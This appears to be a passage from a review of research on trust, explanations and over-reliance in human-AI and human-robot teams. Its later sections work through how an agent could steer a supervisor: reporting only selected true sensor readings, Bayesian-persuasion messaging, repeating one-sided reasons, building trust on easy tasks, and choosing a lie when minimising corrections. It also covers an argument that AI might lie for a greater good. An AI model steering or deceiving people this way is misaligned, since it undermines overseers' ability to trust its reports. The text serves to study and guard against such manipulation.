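| Explanations | Right advice she follows (of 70) | Wrong advice she follows (of 30) | All advice she follows | Good decisions |
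|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 9 | 65 | 77 |
| Convincing | 63 | 21 | 84 | 72 |
| Revealing | 63 | 6 | 69 | 87 |

With convincing explanations, she relies on the robot much more and makes 5 more bad decisions overall. Following more of its right advice prevents 7 bad decisions, but following more of its wrong advice causes 12. If the robot were right on 95 trips, the same change in her behaviour would prevent 9.5 bad decisions and cause 2. So convincing explanations can improve decisions when an agent is nearly always right and make them worse when it often errs, and a questionnaire about trust wouldn't show which had happened.

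People can also agree with an AI system without relying on it, because they had the same answer all along. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer before and after the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, use two measures of this kind. Let $S$ be how often a person switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI was right, and $K$ how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the AI was wrong. If there are only two possible answers and the AI is right in a share $q$ of their disagreements, she ends up right in a share

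$$qS+(1-q)K$$

of them. Someone who always gives in has an $S$ of 1 and a $K$ of 0, and someone who never listens has the reverse. Good advice and good explanations should raise both.

### What explanations do to decisions

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. People performed better when they worked with the AI, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, as in the second row of the table.

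Later evidence, including the meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite, has not overturned this result. Mirsky and colleagues conclude that explanations do not consistently help people and AI systems together outperform either alone.

Explanations are more likely to help when the person lacks information and the agent's plan is sound. In *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020) had people make salads with a robot in a video game. The robot worked out the fastest division of labour and estimated from the person's movements which plan she was following. When she seemed too unlikely to be following the robot's plan, it told her what each of them should be doing and showed her pictures of the situation before and after the action. Gao and colleagues report that these explanations significantly improved teamwork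 and people's opinion of the robot. However, they assume that the robot knows everything the team needs to know, in which case following it more often can hardly do harm.

*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots in group conversations, shows how differently the measures can turn out. It presents a system that decides whom a robot should address and whether it should, for example, ask a question or acknowledge a remark. One version makes this choice in a single step, while the other breaks it into stages, such as whether to address one person or everyone and whether to start a topic or respond to one. The explanations came from decision trees that imitate each version, so they only approximate how the system decided.

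Twenty people watched clips of the robot talking with two others. Each person compared the two explanations side by side for four clips, which gave 80 choices:

| Choice | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Explanation in stages | 45 |
| Single-step explanation | 23 |
| Both equally good | 7 |
| Neither | 5 |

The preference for staged explanations was statistically significant ($p=0.014$). But when people rated the explanations separately, their satisfaction averaged 3.59 for staged explanations and 3.34 for single-step ones, a difference that could be due to chance. These ratings don't establish the claim in the paper's summary that people rated the staged explanations as more helpful.

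Participants in the study also predicted whom the robot would address and what kind of remark it would make. They did about equally well with either explanation or with none. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several remarks would often have been reasonable. Each person also made only two predictions with each type of explanation, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it provided no evidence that the explanation people preferred helped them understand the robot.

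### Trust in a robot that shares the person's priorities

In the scout game, explanations helped players understand the robots but did not change how much players trusted them. Trust may depend more on whether the agent's goals match the person's. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, using a simulation in which the player's soldier searches 40 sites in a town, some of which hide gunmen. At each site, an AI adviser recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. Deploying the robot takes about 15 seconds, but the player loses health points if the soldier meets a gunman without it.

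Players chose how to balance health against time. One adviser assumed that players shared its priorities. A second estimated their priorities but still based its advice on its own. A third estimated their priorities and adopted them. Each player completed a mission with each adviser and used a slider after every site to rate their trust in it.

In the first experiment, with 30 students, the advisers that learned started with an estimate of what players wanted, based on earlier players of the same game. In the second, with 24 students, they started without one.

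| | Assumes shared priorities | Learns but doesn't adapt | Learns and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, good starting estimate | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average trust, no starting estimate | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed at 40 sites, no starting estimate | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team score, no starting estimate | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adapting made no difference to trust when the starting estimate was good, because there was little left to learn. Players said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the one that didn't learn (3.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and colleagues suspect that the adaptive adviser's small adjustments made it seem less predictable.

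When the adviser had no good starting estimate, adapting to players raised their trust and lowered their workload. Players also felt they had performed better, although the differences in team score were not statistically significant. According to Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, the likely reason is that players could usually see enough to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices with all three advisers, and the adaptive one agreed with them more often. An adviser that adapts to a person with poor judgement might gain that person's trust in the same way.

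Bhat and colleagues also simulated different levels of danger and found that a mismatch in priorities damages trust mainly when the danger is high. Their assumptions show why. Let $w$ be the weight on health and $1-w$ the weight on time, and let $p$ be the chance that a gunman is inside. In the simulation, an unprotected meeting with a gunman and a wait for the armoured robot are each worth 10 points before weighting. It is therefore better to wait when

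$$p>\frac{1-w}{w}.$$

A person with a $w$ of 0.7 wants the armoured robot whenever $p$ exceeds 43%. For an adviser with a $w$ of 0.5, the threshold is 100%, so it never recommends that robot. The two disagree only at dangerous sites, where $p$ exceeds 43%, and a dangerous town has more of these.

Even shared priorities don't guarantee trust. The simulation models average trust as

$$\frac{\alpha_0+v^s n_s}{\alpha_0+v^s n_s+\beta_0+v^f n_f},$$

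where $n_s$ and $n_f$ count the adviser's successes and failures, $v^s$ and $v^f$ set how much each one matters, and $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ represent trust at the start. Advice counts as a failure if the other option would have turned out better. Suppose $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are both 4, a success adds 1, and a failure adds 2. A very cautious adviser recommends the armoured robot at ten sites, and three of them have gunmen. At the other seven, the wait was unnecessary, so trust falls from 0.50 to 0.28. This can happen even if the person is equally cautious and would have made the same choices, because she judges each recommendation by how it turned out.

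The finding about danger comes only from simulation, because the 2024 paper's study with people used just one level of danger, with gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites. That study's results are identical to those of the second experiment above, so it appears to describe the same 24 students and doesn't independently confirm the result.

### Agreement among several AIs

A person who gets the same advice from several AI systems may treat it as strong evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this online with 348 people. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. Each person judged 50 cases of one type and answered before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs. Every AI was right 70% of the time and gave a short explanation.

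Advice from three AIs led to more accurate final answers than advice from one when people predicted income (73.7% correct, against 70.6%) and dating choices (68% against 64%), but not when they predicted reoffending. Advice from five AIs was not significantly better than advice from one in any task. In most conditions, people became more confident after reading the advice, however many AIs gave it.

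People's reliance depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed with each other. The table covers cases with three AIs where the person's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a correct majority: AIs unanimous | AIs split | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: AIs unanimous | AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
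| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity therefore made people accept more good advice and more bad advice. In the income task, $S$ rose by 44 points and $K$ fell by 39. By the earlier formula, this helps only if the majority is right in more than 47% of the disagreements. People's accuracy in disagreements was 57% with a unanimous panel and 51% with a split one. Some of this small difference may come from the cases themselves, since Tsuchiya and Baba didn't randomize which cases the AIs agreed on.

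Agreement between similar advisers is also weaker evidence than it looks. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. But these AIs were decision trees from a single model trained on the same 500 cases, so they could easily share mistakes. Similarly, if three warehouse robots with the same map all report a pallet, their reports could give the supervisor no more evidence than one report would.

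Disagreement among AIs can prompt people to think, but too much of it gives them little guidance. With five AIs, a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, and people's final answers were still better than their first ones. When the AIs split three to two, their advice no longer significantly improved accuracy.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

A supervisor can place her trust well only if she can tell which advice led to a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this in a naval game. The player divides five aircraft between attack and defence over seven minutes. One AI adviser recommends how many to use for attack, and another recommends how many to use for defence. Because each decision affects what the player can do later, it's hard to tell afterwards which decision determined the outcome.

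The timing of the defence mattered most. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending aircraft immediately and in a group, but players who sent them later and gradually scored higher. Yet after bad games, many of the 26 players kept their defence strategy and switched from attacking early to attacking late, although the timing of attacks mattered less. They did this much less often after good games.

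Parakh and Feigh conclude that players were blaming the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. They infer this from what players changed, but acknowledge that players may have delayed attacks to keep aircraft in reserve for defence, which is an understandable response to losing. The game's difficulty also varied from round to round, so some bad scores may have been due more to a strong enemy than to anyone's advice.

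In a warehouse, one agent might plan the robot's routes while another decides the packing sequence. If the supervisor sees only how many orders shipped by evening, she may start overruling the route planner because its detours are easy to notice, even though a poor packing sequence caused the delay. It would help more to rerun the day in a simulation, changing one agent's decisions at a time, and show her how many more orders would have shipped with each change. Explaining each detour won't correct her mistake.

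### Why people skip the check

People who accept a wrong recommendation are not necessarily careless. Suppose the robot is wrong on 5% of trips, each error loses four minutes, and a careful reading of its explanation catches 80% of errors. Reading the explanation then saves

$$0.05\times0.8\times4=0.16\text{ minutes}$$

per trip on average, or about 10 seconds. If reading it properly takes 20 seconds, she saves time by not reading it. The more reliable the robot becomes, the less reason she has to check, and more of its remaining errors go unnoticed.

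This calculation considers only her time. If the robot's errors endanger people in the corridor, a check may be well worth 20 seconds, but she has little reason to make it when someone else bears the risk. Her estimate of the error rate can also be out of date, because if she has stopped checking, she won't notice when the robot gets worse.

One remedy is to make the check quicker. Looking at a photograph of the pallet might take three seconds, compared with 20 seconds to read a description of every route. Another is to ask for a check only when the robot is unsure. Suppose the robot flags ten trips in every hundred, and those ten include half of its errors. Checking all hundred trips takes about 33 minutes and saves 16 minutes, while checking only the flagged trips takes about 3 minutes and saves 8. But if the robot flags too many trips, the supervisor will start to approve them without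 checking them. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that handing someone a decision doesn't help if she lacks the time, context or expertise to make it.

Designers can also prompt people to think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait for the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues call such measures *cognitive forcing functions* and report that they reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. The designs that reduced over-reliance most were the ones people liked least, so a company that judges a system by user ratings may remove the feature that improves decisions.

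People can over-rely on AI even after reading its explanations. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had to give their own answer first and then identify the features that each AI had mentioned, which they could do without considering whether the AI's reasons were good. In the income task, they abandoned correct answers 79% of the time when three AIs unanimously gave the wrong one. The study had no group without these steps, so the steps may still have reduced over-reliance.

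### Steering someone with true statements

To explain well, an agent needs to predict what a person will notice, remember and accept. It can use the same predictions to steer her toward its own goals. For example, Harding and colleagues' rule chooses messages by their usefulness to the listener. If a designer replaced usefulness with the chance that she approves a robot's plan, the program would choose the most persuasive message, with no change to its model of her.

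The agent can do this without lying. Suppose the company that leases out the robot wants to keep it out of the corridor because the rough floor wears down its wheels. The travel times are again 10 minutes for a clear corridor, 20 for a blocked one and 14 for the long route, so the supervisor should choose the long route only if the corridor is more than 40% likely to be blocked. It is blocked on 30% of mornings, so without further information she chooses the corridor.

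The robot has five independent sensor readings, each right 70% of the time. Two indicate a blockage and three indicate a clear corridor. If the robot reports all five, her estimate of the chance of a blockage falls to 16% and she chooses the corridor. If it reports only the two that indicate a blockage, and she doesn't know about the others, her estimate rises to 70% and she chooses the long route. Everything the robot tells her in that case is true, but her decision loses 2.4 minutes on average.

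She could protect herself by asking how many readings there were. But an agent can influence even someone who knows exactly how it selects its messages, as the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), which Mirsky and colleagues cite on selective disclosure. Suppose the robot has a camera and always knows whether it can get through. Over 100 mornings, the corridor is as follows:

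| State of the corridor | Mornings | The robot's message |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 30 | "There is something in the corridor" |
| Something there, but the robot can pass | 44 | "There is something in the corridor" |
| Empty | 26 | "The corridor is empty" |

Both messages are always true. When she hears that there is something in the corridor, the chance that the corridor is blocked is 30 out of 74, or 40.5%, which is just enough for her to choose the long route. She now chooses it on 74 mornings, although the corridor is blocked on only 30. The robot has almost completely controlled her decision. Her trips average 12.96 minutes, about two seconds less than the 13 minutes they would average if the robot told her nothing. If it told her whether it could get through, they would average 11.2 minutes.

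A person with limited memory is even easier to influence. In the earlier example of CoXAM's memory model, reading a number twice instead of once made a person almost three times as likely to recall it. So a robot could repeat its reasons for the long route and mention the reasons against it only once. When deciding, the supervisor would mostly remember the reasons for the route, even though the robot had told her both sides.

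An agent can also shape trust through its actions. Bhat and colleagues describe a robot arm that first moves easy objects to gain people's trust, then moves harder ones once people are less likely to interrupt. The arm's early record makes it look more reliable than it will be with the harder objects, although this approach may be harmless, since beginners often start with easy jobs. People need to know how well the arm handles the harder objects before they stop watching it.

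Mirsky and colleagues point out that conversational agents can also sound confident, warm or sympathetic regardless of how competent they are. Users may give an assistant more work if it agrees with them than if it corrects them. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish such influence from ordinary unreliability, because someone may have designed the influence to serve a purpose. The supervisor therefore has to judge both whether the robot is competent and whose interests it serves.

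### Should an explanation be plausible or true?

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) argue that an explanation for ordinary users doesn't have to give the real reason for a system's behaviour. They consider a service robot that has surprised someone, where the explanation should make her more comfortable with the robot and help her use it better. They suggest that an explanation she is likely to understand or accept may serve this purpose better than the true one, as long as it plausibly accounts for the behaviour she is likely to see.

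There is a case for giving users a simple explanation that isn't strictly true. The true explanation of a neural network's choice may be millions of numbers, which nobody can use. People also manage with approximate explanations of each other, and don't always know their own reasons. If a simple explanation correctly predicts what a robot will do in every situation its users meet, they may lose nothing by believing it.

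But Sheh and Monteath also provide many of the arguments against it. They consider it vital to know whether an explanation comes from the system's actual decision process when correcting a fault, predicting the behaviour of a critical system or holding someone responsible. An explanation made up afterwards may fit everything the robot has done so far but fail in a new situation, and testing is generally the only way to find such failures. The user may also be unable to tell which kind of explanation she has received.

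Sheh and Monteath deal with this by setting different requirements for different applications. That is hard when the same person has several roles. On most days, the warehouse supervisor just wants to know that the robot is working properly. But when it keeps taking the long route after the pallet has gone, she has to find the fault. If it has been telling her that it avoids pallets when it actually follows a weekday setting, she will check the map and the camera instead of the setting.

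An explanation can be both simple and true. "I have a setting that sends me this way on weekdays" is as easy to understand as the story about the pallet, but it may reassure her less. When the agent can't recover the real reason, it can offer its best guess and say that it is a guess.

### Lies within model reconciliation

Model reconciliation allows only corrections that bring the person's model closer to the agent's. Without that requirement, a search for the smallest set of corrections may return false statements instead of true ones.

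On the morning when a pallet blocks the corridor, the supervisor has heard that the yard gate is open. She believes that the corridor takes 10 minutes and the yard 12. To justify the long route truthfully, the robot has to tell her both that the corridor is blocked and that the ramp in the yard is too steep. It could also make the long route look best with one false statement, that the route takes nine minutes today. A program that minimises the number of corrections would choose the lie because it takes one statement instead of two, even if nobody designed the program to deceive her.

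Tathagata Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati argue in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019) that an agent able to model people's beliefs could manipulate them for some greater good, even when it is cooperating with them and nobody intends any harm. They also asked people how they would view such manipulation in an imagined team, and compared the moral problem with a doctor's decision about what to tell a patient.

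The case for lying is strongest in an emergency, when a commander has no time for the full explanation and a short falsehood would get her to approve the right plan. Even then, the robot can usually say something true that is just as short, such as "take the long route, I'll explain later". A falsehood would also affect her later decisions. For example, a supervisor who is falsely told that the long route takes nine minutes will tell the packers to expect the robot five minutes too early. If she times a trip and discovers the lie, she may stop believing the robot even when a pallet really is blocking the corridor.

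### Safeguards

Mirsky and colleagues draw on existing research to propose several protections against misplaced trust and deception. They report no tests of their own.

They propose judging an agent by whether people delegate, check and intervene at the right times, and not only by whether they approve of it. The agent should base its statements of confidence on its record at the same task. The robot could say that it has been right about 70% of blockages in this corridor. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2024 study with human participants on how language models' expressions of uncertainty affect reliance. The study shows that wording matters, but the robot's figure would still have to be accurate, and the supervisor would have to know how to use it.

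Another proposal is for the agent to estimate how much the person trusts it and act to reduce trust it hasn't earned. Bhat and colleagues tested a robot that tracks trust, but they measured whether trust rose when the robot adapted to people, so their results don't show whether a robot can lower excessive trust without also making people ignore its good advice. A company may also be reluctant to add a feature that makes its product less persuasive.

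Mirsky and colleagues also want people to be able to trace a claim to its evidence and dispute its premises. The supervisor could then ask for the camera picture behind "there is something in the corridor" and see that the robot can get past. Trials have tested parts of this idea. They examined whether the assistive robot could repair its records and whether people liked being able to edit CogInstrument's diagram of their reasons, but not whether people can catch an agent that is trying to mislead them. The protection also fails if the supervisor never has time to ask for the picture.

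When several agents compete, the rules can sometimes make truthful reporting each agent's best strategy. Suppose two scheduling agents want the same robot at the same time, and each reports how many minutes the robot would save it. The agent that reports the higher figure gets the robot, and the other agent's figure is deducted from the winner's budget of minutes. If the robot would save the first agent 6 minutes and the second 8, the first would end up 2 minutes worse off by claiming 10, because it would give up 8 minutes to save 6. Economists have proved that truthful reports are optimal under rules like these, provided that the agents' interests and options fit the proof's assumptions. The proof doesn't cover a robot that chooses which true facts to show a supervisor.

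Other proposals combine an agent's own experience of a partner with reports from third parties, or model how a sophisticated deceiver might reason. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that language models could serve as fluent opponents for testing these defences, but that only studies with people can establish how people respond. Such a study could give participants agents that select true facts to steer them, and compare how often participants notice the steering with and without each safeguard.
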